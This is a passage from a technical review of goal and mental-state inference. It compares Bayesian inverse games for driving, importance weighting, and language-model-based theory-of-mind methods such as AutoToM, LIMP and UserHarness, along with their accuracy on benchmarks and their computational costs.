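A car that has just appeared has no trajectory to learn from, but its turn signal may already be flashing. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the autoencoder to use an image as well as the trajectory. DINOv3, an existing vision network, summarizes the image as 768 numbers, which go into the encoder alongside the trajectory. The latent variable grows to 64 numbers.

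The goal decoder and the solver still reconstruct the trajectory from z, and a separate network decodes the image from the same z, so the game does not need to include the image. If blue cars tend to turn left, training links colour and turning direction through z, and the encoder can infer a left turn from the colour before the car has moved. Training used 700 episodes and again took about 14 hours.

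Jain and colleagues tested two kinds of visual clue in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with 500 runs for each version of the network. In the first test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. When the other car turned left and reached the intersection first, the robot collided in 0.0% of trials when the network received images and 1.57% when it did not. In the second test, colour gave no information, but a fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which always went straight, while cars turned left half the time. In trials with a left-turning car, the collision rates were 0.58% with images and 1.73% without.

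These differences are too small to show that images made driving safer. The percentages fit two collisions versus none in the first test and three versus one in the second. The evidence that images made the ride more comfortable is stronger. When the other vehicle went straight, the robot with images often recognized this early and avoided unnecessary steering. Without images, it kept allowing for a left turn, so in the truck test it stayed further from the trucks.

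The clues were also always reliable, in training and in the tests. No truck in the training data turned left, so nothing in training led the network to assign any probability to a left-turning truck. If the robot met one, a solver could find that a left turn best explained the truck's movements, but this design no longer runs the solver's check.

### Putting the score back

In principle, the solver could check the samples in use, with an importance weight for each sampled value of z:

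w(z) = p(y | z) × p(z) ÷ q(z | y)

Weighting z is easier than weighting the goal. A weight for the goal would require the probability that the network proposes that goal, which has no simple formula because many values of z can decode to nearly the same point. But p(z) and q(z | y) are both normal distributions with known formulas. Each z leads to exactly one goal, so the weight for z can also be used for the goal.

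Computing p(y | z) takes the most time because it requires solving a game for each sample. In the 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues, a planner that solved one game per time step took about 8 milliseconds per game with three cars and 31 with seven. At 8 milliseconds each, solving the games for 1,000 samples one after another would take 8 seconds, compared with 7 milliseconds to draw the samples. Twenty samples would take 0.16 seconds, and solving their games in parallel could bring this below the 0.1 seconds between time steps in those tests. These estimates are rough because the games differed in length and in how the cars interacted.

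Jain and colleagues write down the same ratio when deriving their training loss but don't calculate it when using the method. No published inverse-game method appears to weight such samples when inferring an agent's objective.

Other fields already do something similar. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) uses a network to estimate what produced a gravitational wave, then corrects the estimate by weighting the network's samples with the exact likelihood. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such weighting is practical only if the network's estimate is already close to the posterior.

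The autoencoder's guesses may not be close enough for importance sampling, because its training minimizes the reverse divergence, which tends to make them too concentrated. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) uses the importance weights partly as a test. If a few very large weights dominate, it rejects the network's answer and switches to a slower method. A robot could similarly slow down while it solves more games.

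As in any importance sampling, the weights would not correct for wrong costs or a wrong prior. If the game has multiple equilibria, the true goal may also get a very low weight because the human's actions fit a different equilibrium from the one the solver found. This can happen when the solver predicts that the human will wait, but the human goes first.

The 2022 work by Liu and colleagues still uses the solver after the network is trained. In one test with seven cars, a small network trained through the solver supplied a first guess, which the solver then refined against the observations. This cut computing time by more than 60% with a slight loss in performance. But the method produced a single estimate, which could not show a robot that a second goal was almost as likely.

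Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, come closer to weighting samples at run time, although they sample plans rather than objectives. A network proposes 200 trajectories for each of five agents that have to cross paths. A game solver then repeatedly reweights them, giving less weight to those likely to conflict with the other agents' plans. The collision rate was 1.0%, compared with 8.0% for the network alone, and each time step took 0.08 seconds.

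The other agents followed a different game model that the method had no access to, which makes this a harder test than the intersection. The method shows that a game solver can improve a network's proposals in real time. But Sun and colleagues use another neural network to represent the cost of an interaction, so the method doesn't infer a readable objective.

### Replacing the planner instead

A network can also replace the planner while the inference stays explicit. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single person making a simple movement, such as throwing a bean bag at a target. The person sees the distance imprecisely, has prior beliefs about where targets tend to be, and faces penalties for missing or for effort. For most penalty functions, the best throw has no exact formula, so inference requires recalculating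 it for every setting of these quantities that is tried.

Their network learns to output the best action for any setting. It needs no solved examples, because the training loss is the person's expected cost. Training took 10 minutes. A standard sampling algorithm then used the network in place of the planner and drew 20,000 samples from the posterior for 60 throws in 10 seconds. In a case with an exact formula, the network recovered the true settings as accurately as the formula did.

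This arrangement has a different weakness. The sampling algorithm checks every setting against the data, but a badly trained network would make that check inaccurate. Even an accurate check can leave the answer ambiguous. Someone who keeps throwing short may expect nearer targets or may dislike overshooting. In simulations, Straub and colleagues could estimate both the belief and the cost much better when some targets were harder to see than others, because blur makes people rely more on their prior beliefs but doesn't change their costs.

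The same idea might make scoring practical in games. A network trained to imitate the game solver could score all 1,000 samples quickly, and the exact solver could then recheck the few with the largest weights.

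## Language models as proposers, planners and scorers

A network that imitates a planner normally needs training for each new kind of scene. A language model may not, because it has already learned a lot from text about how people pursue goals. It can also take a scene described in ordinary words, whereas the planners so far needed a grid, a set of blocks or a system of equations.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mark, who is looking for a salmon in a simulated apartment. He opens and closes the stove and four kitchen cabinets, then reaches for the microwave. There are three ways a language model could help infer whether he thinks the salmon is inside, and they differ in how much of the reasoning they leave explicit.

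A language model used as a translator turns the description into a formal scene that lists the rooms and containers, what Mark can see from each place, and how much effort each step takes. A conventional planner then calculates how probable his actions are under each goal and belief. The Neurosymbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE, 2023) does this for written descriptions, and LIRAS (2025) does it for images as well. If the translation leaves out a cabinet, all the scores may be wrong, but the planner still applies the same rule to every hypothesis.

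As a proposer, the language model lists what Mark might want or believe, and another part of the system scores these possibilities. The joystick-controlled robot arm described earlier works this way.

As a scorer, the language model also estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. For example, it might estimate how likely Mark would be to open the microwave if he wanted a salmon and thought there was none inside. A program can prompt the model with this question and use the probability it assigns to a particular reply as the estimate. No planner runs, so the only explicit parts left are the variables, the assumptions about which ones affect which, and the arithmetic of Bayes' rule.

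Many recent systems use one language model as both proposer and scorer. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues follow the pattern of sequential Monte Carlo. Their language model generates hypotheses about someone's mental state and weights them as observations come in. When the same model proposes and scores the hypotheses, it isn't obvious that Bayes' rule adds anything over asking the model the question directly.

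### One restaurant closed

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) compared the two approaches on a small puzzle. A diner can choose a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant, but can see only the Chinese one at first. The diner walks past it to a room with a view of the Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the diner prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If the Japanese restaurant had been open, the same route would suggest weak or inconsistent preferences.

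GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote 20 hypotheses about the diner's tastes, each with a starting probability of 5%. In the full method, GPT-4o considers one hypothesis per call and estimates the probability of each possible move under that hypothesis. The method then updates the hypotheses' probabilities with Bayes' rule, using ordinary arithmetic. With 20 hypotheses and four moves, this takes about 80 calls.

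| Method | Japanese closed: probability of the best explanation | Japanese open: probability of three hypotheses that fit weak preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls and Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| The same steps in a single prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct, a general reasoning method | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Direct question | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Reflexion, another general method | 0.3% | 10.4% |

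When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave the best explanation a final probability below the initial 5%, so watching the diner made its inference worse. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the diner liked Chinese food best, apparently because the walk ended at the Chinese food.

The single prompt called for the same reasoning as the full method, so the difference between 11.9% and 48.4% comes from how the work was divided. The test doesn't show whether the separate calls or the outside arithmetic mattered more, because both changed together. It was also small, with one route, two versions of the world and ten runs of each method per version.

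### Moving someone else's book

Social scenes are harder because the observer may have to infer what one person thinks another wants. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 225 simulated household scenes with two people, shown partly in video and partly in text. In one scene, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah later moves it to the coffee table. She may be hindering him, or helping because she believes he wanted it on the coffee table.

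Several explanations can fit the same actions, so each question supplies assumptions that narrow them down. For instance, a question about Sarah's social goal might state what she knew. These assumptions make the 900 multiple-choice questions fair to mark, but easier than the Alice and Bob problem, in which the observer had to consider Alice's goal and Bob's intentions together.

Shi and colleagues also introduced a method called LIMP, for Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning. It works as follows:

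1. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, lists the actions in the video. GPT-4o combines them with the text and fills in gaps, such as an object too small to recognize.
2. GPT-4o turns each answer option into a hypothesis about one person, with three parts: a belief about where things are, a social goal, and a belief about the other person's goal.
3. For everything that person does or says, GPT-4o estimates its probability under each hypothesis, given what both people have done and said so far.
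4. LIMP multiplies these probabilities together and picks the option with the highest result.

The method starts from the interactive POMDP but does not calculate beliefs about beliefs. Its prompts include the history of both people's actions and words, and GPT-4o must account for what each person could have learned from it. This avoids nested sets of particles, but the prompts get longer as the scene goes on.

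| Percentage correct | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o alone | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

The human scores come from 18 people who answered a sample of 90 questions, with three people per question. Guessing would get about 33%.

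Most of LIMP's advantage came from scoring the hypotheses. Without inverse planning, its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.3%. GPT-4o got only 53.2% even when it received the correct list of actions, so better vision alone didn't help much. Shi and colleagues explain that language models are better at predicting behaviour from a mental state than at inferring the mental state from behaviour. GPT-4o can write a lie that someone trying to hinder another person would tell, but it often fails to recognize such a lie when asked what the speaker intended. In one example, Jessica knew there was no beer in the fridge but sent Michael there to find some. Gemini judged that she was helping him simply because she had answered.

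The method therefore depends on how well the language model estimates the probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did no better than guessing because it failed to capture the concept of hindering, and Bayes' rule can't correct for that. In *Help or Hinder*, by contrast, the planner produces hindering when ρ is negative, so it doesn't need to learn the concept from text.

LIMP also can't recover from some errors in the video description. In another scene, Gemini wrongly reported that Michael took wine from a bathroom cabinet. LIMP concluded that the wine was there and that Sarah had been helping Michael when she sent him to look, although she was misleading him.

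In one respect, the multiple-choice format makes the task much easier than real-world goal inference. LIMP gets its hypotheses from the answer options, which always include the right answer. The coverage problem, where a proposer never suggests the true goal, therefore hardly arises.

### A model that chooses its own variables

LIMP always uses the same three variables, which its designers chose for scenes with two people. Other questions need different ones. If someone's view is never blocked, for example, there may be no reason to model beliefs separately from the facts. AutoToM uses a language model to choose the variables too, along with how much of the past to consider. It needs no training of its own and works as follows:

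1. The language model identifies what the question is about, such as a belief, and lists the relevant situations, actions and utterances in order.
2. Starting with only the last moment, it proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer the question. They can include a goal, a belief, an observation and, for nested questions, a belief about another person's mind.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable.
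4. It discards values that are very unlikely given what is already known, such as an observation that the person could not have made.
5. It estimates each remaining conditional probability, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. Ordinary arithmetic combines these into a probability for each answer.
6. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds the variable that helps most. If no variable helps enough, it includes one earlier moment and repeats the process.

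Each moment has 30 possible combinations of variables, so two moments have 900. AutoToM tries only a few and reuses probabilities it has already estimated.

To choose between combinations, it gives each one a utility:

utility = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

Here H is the entropy of the answer, −Σ p × ln p, which measures uncertainty. It is zero if one answer has all the probability, and ln 2, or 0.693, if two answers are equally likely. AutoToM accepts an answer when the utility reaches −0.693.

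In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes what she observed and believed, but not her goal. It gives both answers a probability of 0.50, so the utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, slightly too low for AutoToM to accept the model. Adding her goal of making a beautiful bouquet lets her action count as evidence, since someone with that goal would not use roses she knew were damaged. The probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the utility to −0.195.

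In the example of Mark and the salmon, AutoToM divides the scene into 23 moments but needs only the last, when Mark opens the microwave. He would be unlikely to open it if he thought the salmon was somewhere else, so AutoToM gives a probability of 0.998 that he expects to find the salmon inside. His earlier searches of the cupboards add almost no information.

In the first version of the paper, AutoToM made about 30 calls to GPT-4o and used 11,300 tokens (word fragments) per question. The table compares its averages over five benchmarks with those of simpler versions of AutoToM.

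| Version | Accuracy | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 80.9% | 30 | 11,300 |
| Keeps unlikely values | 80.2% | 48 | 17,300 |
| Never adds variables | 76.9% | 27 | 11,000 |
| Uses only the last moment | 68.7% | 17 | 7,200 |
| Uses every moment | 78.0% | 50 | 21,600 |
| Always uses a POMDP | 72.0% | 36 | 15,000 |

Models that the researchers specified by hand reached 82.7%, so automatic selection lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. In a revised version, AutoToM's accuracy on MMToM-QA, the benchmark with Mark's salmon, rose from 75.5% to 83.0%. Its average accuracy is now 82.4%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o without AutoToM.

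### Confidence and correctness

AutoToM's utility rewards confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If AutoToM had assigned a probability of 0.97 to the belief that the roses were damaged, the utility would still have been −0.195. The formula does not measure how well a model explains what the person did.

This objection depends on how good the language model's estimates are. Suppose AutoToM's probabilities are calibrated, so that answers to which it gives 0.97 are right 97% of the time. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the true answer then averages Σ p × ln p, which is −H, where H is the entropy. Lower entropy therefore means a higher log probability for the true answer, on average.

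The language model's probability estimates are probably not accurate enough to remove this worry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. The penalty for adding a variable is only 0.02, so moving the probabilities of two answers from 0.50 each to 0.60 and 0.40 is enough to offset it. Estimation error alone could easily produce that shift for an irrelevant variable. AutoToM also picks the variable with the largest gain, which favours errors that make the answer look more certain.

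Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0% when every moment was included. This also suggests that some of the probabilities were wrong, because with correct probabilities, extra evidence would not make the answers worse on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to distracting information. Small errors can also build up when probabilities are multiplied. If the language model overrates a wrong hypothesis by a factor of 1.5 at every step, it overrates it by a factor of about 58 after ten steps. Stopping early may therefore help partly because it limits this build-up.

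On MMToM-QA, the first version of AutoToM also scored lower (75.5%) than a version that always used a POMDP (79.8%). In that case, searching for a confident answer led to a worse choice of variables than not searching. The improvement in the revised version may have removed this weakness. But adding variables raised average accuracy by four percentage points, so choosing by confidence helped more often than it hurt.

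Bayesians usually compare models by the probability each assigns to the observations. Suppose one model gives a person's actions a probability of 0.30 and gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while another gives the actions a probability of 0.02 and the answers 0.97 and 0.03. AutoToM would prefer the second model, although the first gives the actions 15 times the probability. The Bayesian comparison works only if both models predict the same observations. Kavya's first model made no prediction about her action, so the two versions of her model can't be compared this way without changes.

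The benchmarks also favor a method that seeks confidence, because their questions have one clearly best answer. When Alice had picked up only her first block, nine pairs of blocks could still be her goal, and a good observer would have remained uncertain. AutoToM would respond to that uncertainty by continuing to add variables and earlier moments. Zhang and colleagues report in the conference version that AutoToM can produce confidence estimates like those of people, which is encouraging, though people can also be overconfident.

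To answer nested questions about what one person thinks another believes, AutoToM samples a single possible state of the world from the first person's belief and treats it as true. This raises a problem similar to that of giving each simulated Bob only one proposal, which made him certain of whatever he happened to sample. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, AutoToM's accuracy fell from 75% for questions about one person's belief to 55% for the deepest questions, which have four levels. The accuracy of GPT-4o alone fell from 65% to 25%. But SimToM, which prompts a language model to take a character's perspective, scored 71.0% on the whole benchmark, against 72.5% for AutoToM, a difference of three questions out of 200.

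### Newer models without the Bayesian step

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, on the same five benchmarks. They asked the questions directly and with two more elaborate prompts. The "paradox" prompt has the model assume each answer in turn and look for contradictions. The "ledger" prompt has it organize its reasoning around what each person observes, believes, wants and does.

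| Percentage correct | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 79.7 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4, paradox prompt | 89.1 | 93.8 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 80.2 | 92.0 | 64.2 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
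| GPT-OSS-120B, ledger prompt | 77.4 | 97.1 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 75.1 | 79.7 |

AutoToM still has the highest average here, even though it uses the oldest language model. But its lead has shrunk from 19 percentage points over GPT-4o to less than 3 over the best of the newer models, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from MMToM-QA. When asked directly on that benchmark, GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing between two answers. The newer models are well ahead on BigToM, which has everyday stories like Kavya's. On the other three benchmarks, their best scores are close to AutoToM's or higher.

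The comparison is rough. Qian and colleagues gave the newer models only text, while AutoToM also received information extracted from the videos, which may account for some of the gap on MMToM-QA. AutoToM's Hi-ToM score comes from a subset of 200 short stories. Some of the other prompting results are suspiciously low. With the paradox prompt, one small model got 0% on Hi-ToM, far below guessing, so some models may have been marked wrong for answering in the wrong format. The fairest test would give AutoToM and a direct prompt the same recent language model, but these figures don't include such a test.

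UserHarness itself scored much higher than any of these methods, without using Bayes' rule. It keeps a record of what each person in a story has observed and believes, and updates it by simple rules. For example, a person who doesn't see an object move still believes it is in the old place, and a message changes only its recipients' beliefs. A language model translates the story into this form and checks the reasoning, and UserHarness picks the answer that fits the record. It averaged 95.6% with GPT-5.4 and still averaged 92.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, the same small model that failed as a scorer in LIMP, though the task here was much easier.

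So keeping track of who knows what, and not the probabilities, may partly explain why AutoToM and LIMP did well. But a version of UserHarness that used only rules, with no language model, got 100% on ToMi, 91.3% on MMToM-QA and 93.7% on MuMA-ToM, though only 6.8% on BigToM. Qian and colleagues had refined these rules using the test questions, but not the answers, so the rules may exploit patterns particular to these benchmarks. They warn that some of the benchmarks may overstate how well language models understand other minds. A benchmark that a few rules can solve is also weak evidence that AutoToM's more general method is needed.

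UserHarness also needs only about 156 to 187 output tokens per question. AutoToM's 11,300 tokens probably include its prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but AutoToM is clearly a much larger operation.

Qian and colleagues also tested the language model as a judge, letting it overrule UserHarness's answer whenever it judged the reasoning to be wrong. Accuracy fell for every model they tried. Many of the answers the model rejected were right, and it missed most of the real mistakes. More capable models were not reliably better at this.

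Newer models also have trouble being consistent. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a different benchmark with models from 2026 and found that they still lag behind people on a strict measure, which gives credit only if a model answers every question about a scenario correctly.

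## How much computation is saved, and whether a network is needed

Researchers report the cost of goal inference in different units. The AutoToM team counts calls to a language model, Jha and colleagues count hypotheses, and others count sampled paths or seconds. A method can look fast in one unit and slow in another, because "fast" can mean several things:

- The observer considers fewer hypotheses.
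- It makes fewer planner calls, where one call scores one hypothesis against one observed action.
- It takes less time per observed action, which determines whether a helper or a car can keep up.
- It uses less computation in total, including training.

### Why a particle count is not a running time

In the Construction experiment, the hybrid considered 6 hypotheses instead of 90, but it may do more planning than exact inference unless it stores and reuses its earlier scores. It samples new proposals at every step and scores each one from the start of the episode, so without reuse, six particles take 6 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 7,650 planner calls over 50 steps. Exact inference can keep a running score for each of its 90 hypotheses, which takes only 90 × 50 = 4,500 calls. Storing scores should help the hybrid a lot, because the same likely goals keep coming up.

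Some particles also take more computation than others. To score a hypothesis about Bob, the observer has to simulate what Bob infers about Alice, while scoring a hypothesis about Alice only requires computing a route. The main text of the paper gives particle counts but no running times, so we can't tell from it how much time the hybrid saved.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed exact inference, their hybrid and the proposer alone on one laptop, using the task of guessing a word from stacked letters. The faster planner searches outwards from the current situation and updates its plan every second step. The slower one uses A* and updates every step.

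| Method | Seconds per action, faster planner | Probability of true word | Seconds per action, slower planner | Probability of true word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Hybrid, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.32 | 0.186 |
| Hybrid, 20 particles | 0.44 | 0.173 | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Hybrid, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 4.73 | 0.203 |
| Proposer alone, 2 samples | 0.0004 | 0.145 | no planner | no planner |

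With the faster planner, the hybrid was about 91 times as fast as exact inference with 2 particles and about 8 times as fast with 50. Using 25 times as many particles took only 12 times as long, probably because the algorithm merges duplicates and reuses earlier calculations.

With two particles, the proposer took about 0.5% of the hybrid's time. The hybrid's speed therefore depends mainly on its few planner calls, which made it 200 times slower than guessing with the proposer alone. A neural network would take longer than this n-gram model, but a few extra milliseconds would hardly matter because planning took about 40 milliseconds per particle. The game-solver network, for example, drew 1,000 samples in 7 milliseconds.

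Extra time can also go into a better planner instead of more particles. Two particles with the slower planner took less time than 20 with the faster one (0.32 seconds versus 0.44) and gave the true word a higher average probability. But results with two particles varied about three times as much from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.225 versus 0.069. A helper usually has to act on a single run, so it might still do better with 20 particles.

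### When training pays for itself

Suppose there are H hypotheses, a planner call costs c, and the hybrid scores K proposals at each step. Running the network once costs q, and training it costs F, including the simulated episodes. Over n observed steps, the total costs are

exact inference = n × H × c

hybrid = F + n × (q + K × c)

network alone = F + n × q

The hybrid becomes cheaper than exact inference once n is larger than

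F ÷ ((H − K) × c − q)

In an example with invented numbers, training uses 5,000 simulated episodes of 50 steps. Each step takes 45 planner calls because the simulated Bob scores all of Alice's possible goals before he moves, so training takes 11.25 million calls. The hybrid then makes 6 calls per observed step instead of the 90 that exact inference needs, which saves 84. Ignoring the computation needed to fit and run the network, the hybrid saves more calls than training used after about 134,000 observed steps, or 2,700 episodes. A robot that observed one step per second for eight hours a day would reach that point in five days. An experiment with 100 test episodes would have only 5,000 steps, so exact inference would use less computation overall.

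How soon the savings offset the computation used in training depends heavily on how the training episodes are made. The network that proposed Alice's goals in Construction learned from episodes in which she acted alone. She plans only for the goal she has, so a step in these episodes might take one planner call instead of 45, and the savings would offset training after about 3,000 steps. If the simulated Bob used a network and six proposals of his own, this would take about 18,000 steps. A hybrid that rescored every episode from the start without storing anything would average 153 calls a step, more than exact inference, so it would never offset the computation used in training.

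A slower planner doesn't necessarily make a network more worthwhile, because the simulated episodes also take proportionally longer to generate. In the next table, which is also invented, fitting the network takes an hour and running it takes 1 millisecond. Everything else is as in the first example.

| One planner call | Exact inference, per step | Hybrid, per step | Steps until training pays for itself |
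|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ms | 0.9 ms | 1.06 ms | Never |
| 0.1 ms | 9 ms | 1.6 ms | 639,000 |
| 1 ms | 90 ms | 7 ms | 179,000 |
| 10 ms | 900 ms | 61 ms | 138,000 |

A slower planner lowers the number of steps, but never below 134,000. At that point, planning accounts for nearly all the training computation, and slowing the planner further doesn't lower the number of steps.

Response time may matter more than total computation, though. Training can run overnight on many computers, but a car may have only a tenth of a second to react. In the last row, the hybrid meets that deadline and exact inference misses it by a wide margin. So the network could be worth training even for a car that never reaches 138,000 steps.

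All of this assumes that the problem stays the same. If someone adds an eleventh block, Alice has 55 possible pairs instead of 45, and a network with 45 outputs can't propose the ten new ones. Either the network must be retrained or those goals must be proposed some other way. A change to the planner is less serious for a hybrid. The new planner scores the old network's proposals, so the proposals' weights are still correct, and the observer only needs more proposals. A network used alone would keep giving answers that fit the old planner. Exact inference needs no retraining in either case.

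### Other ways to be fast

Some large speedups came from better planning or sampling, without a neural proposer. According to its developer (Tan, *Research Statement*), SIPS processes 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor because its planner looks only a short way ahead. That is 100 to 1,000 times faster than the inverse reinforcement learning methods used for comparison, which infer a reward from behaviour and need either computationally intensive learning for each inference or a lot of training beforehand.

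*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) improves the sampling instead. Its observer gets a single picture of an agent, without seeing its actions, so it has to consider where the agent came from as well as where it is going. An earlier method picked a starting point, simulated a whole trip to a possible goal, and rejected the trip if it missed the place where the agent was seen. In a 7 by 7 grid, this took over 300,000 simulated trips per goal.

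The new method starts at the observed place and works backwards. Programs that render 3D scenes similarly trace light from the camera back to its source, because most light that leaves a lamp never reaches the camera. At each backward step, the algorithm chooses a previous position, favouring those from which the agent would probably have moved to the current one. It then adjusts the path's weight to correct for this uneven sampling, as a hybrid does when its network guides the sampling. It stops each path at random so that none continues forever. If the chance of stopping is one in ten at each step, it divides the weight of every path that continues by 0.9 to keep the average correct.

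The new method reportedly gave comparable results with 10 samples per goal, 30,000 times fewer than earlier researchers used. This figure compares sample counts, not running times, and the earlier researchers may have drawn far more samples than they needed. When both methods used 10 samples in the same small grid, the new method's average distance from a near-exact answer was 0.026 and the older method's was 0.063, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the error shrinks as 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of samples, the older method would need only about six times as many samples to match the new one. The advantage was clearer when the agent was stacking blocks. With 10 samples, the distances were 0.358 for the new method and 0.985 for the older one, which sometimes rejected every sample even when it drew 1,000.

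The method also works with two agents. In one demonstration, a guard chases a thief through a museum with four doors, and the observer infers from one picture which agent is the thief and which door is the exit, a choice among only eight combinations. The algorithm scores every possible goal, so its running time grows linearly with the number of goals. Backward sampling reduces the work for each goal, and adding a network that proposes goals could also reduce the number of goals to score.

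### Scoring everything in parallel

Another option is to keep exact inference and run it on a graphics processor (GPU). *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces memo, a programming language for models of agents who think about other agents. A programmer writes what each agent knows, wants and chooses, and memo turns this into operations on large tables of numbers. A GPU can work on many entries of a table at once.

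Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner report in *Building computational models of social cognition in memo* that code written in memo typically runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than previous approaches. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports speedups of 3,000 times or more in some cases. These speedups are probably relative to general-purpose tools that use modern hardware badly. According to PyPI's *memo* page, a 15-line POMDP solver in memo is as fast as a hand-optimized one of 200 lines. An expert could therefore get much of this speed without memo, but would have to write much more code.

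The case for a network is weaker in small problems. If a GPU can score 90 hypotheses in about the time it takes to score six, the network reduces the number of calculations but saves little time.

However, the tables have to fit in memory, and they grow exponentially with the number of agents. With 45 goals per agent, a 1,000-fold speedup allows fewer than two more agents. Six agents would have about 8.3 billion joint hypotheses, which would take 33 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the planner also uses a table, memory can run out with even fewer agents. The positions of two agents and two blocks on a 20 by 20 grid take 25.6 billion entries, and Construction has ten blocks.

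According to its GitHub page, the *memo* language handles only finite lists of hypotheses, although a programmer can divide a continuous quantity into small steps or cut off an endless list after, say, a million entries. The page recommends other languages for particle filters or truly unbounded hypotheses.

### Merging hypotheses, or asking a few simple questions

Much of the computation in nested reasoning comes from the many beliefs another agent might have, but different beliefs often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose Alice tries a door if she thinks the chance it is locked is below 40%, and otherwise walks around. To predict Alice, Bob doesn't need to distinguish a belief of 10% from one of 30% if her plan is the same from then on. He can group her possible beliefs into two models, one in which she tries the door and one in which she walks around.

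Pruning by behavioural equivalence merges possible models of an agent that behave the same way. It can reduce an infinite set of models to a finite one without changing the predictions, which makes exact solutions possible for some interactive POMDPs. It needs no training and loses no accuracy if the merged models behave identically.

Few models meet that condition exactly, because under the Boltzmann rule a slightly different belief usually gives slightly different action probabilities. The observer would therefore have to merge models that are only similar. Finding out which models match can also require planning for each of them first, which is the computation the observer wanted to avoid. Jha and colleagues regard earlier explicit methods, including this one, as robust but unable to scale to complex environments.

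A learned method can also be fast without being a neural network. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about the scene, to infer where vehicles are going. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions needs only ten comparisons to distinguish 1,024 cases. The trees were trained on recorded vehicle trajectories. In tests on two datasets, inference was fast and accuracy was comparable to that of two deep-learning methods and a planning-based method.

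In the formulas for computation, a decision tree is treated like the network used alone, but with a very small q. It still needs training data, and no planner scores its answer for a new situation. Still, it suggests that even a purely learned method may not need a deep network when the goals are few and the useful clues are simple.

### Where a network is worth training

The case for a network is strongest when there are many joint hypotheses. Three agents with 45 possible goals each have 91,125 joint hypotheses. Even if the hybrid scored 1,000 proposals at each step, it would save about 90,000 planner calls per step, which would offset the 11.25 million calls used in training after 125 steps. Training for three agents would probably take more calls than that, but even 100 times as many would be offset after only 12,500 steps.

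Large goal spaces don't always require a neural network. The n-gram proposer needed no simulated episodes and saved about seven seconds per action. A language model also avoids the need for training, but each call can be slow. If a language model call took one second and a planner call took 10 milliseconds, cutting 90 hypotheses to 6 would save 0.84 seconds of planning, less than the second spent on the language model call.

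Training a network also makes more sense when it will be used repeatedly, as in a household helper or a car. A psychologist who wants to model 16 short scenes of ten moves each needs only 160 inferences. At 7.31 seconds each, exact inference would finish in about 20 minutes, less time than setting up the training would take.

Construction is too small to need a network, since a GPU could probably score all 90 hypotheses quickly. Its small size is useful for research because exact inference is still possible, so researchers can measure how closely the hybrid matches it. The savings would matter most in problems too large for exact inference, where researchers can't make that comparison.

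## Whether the inferred goal can still be read and checked

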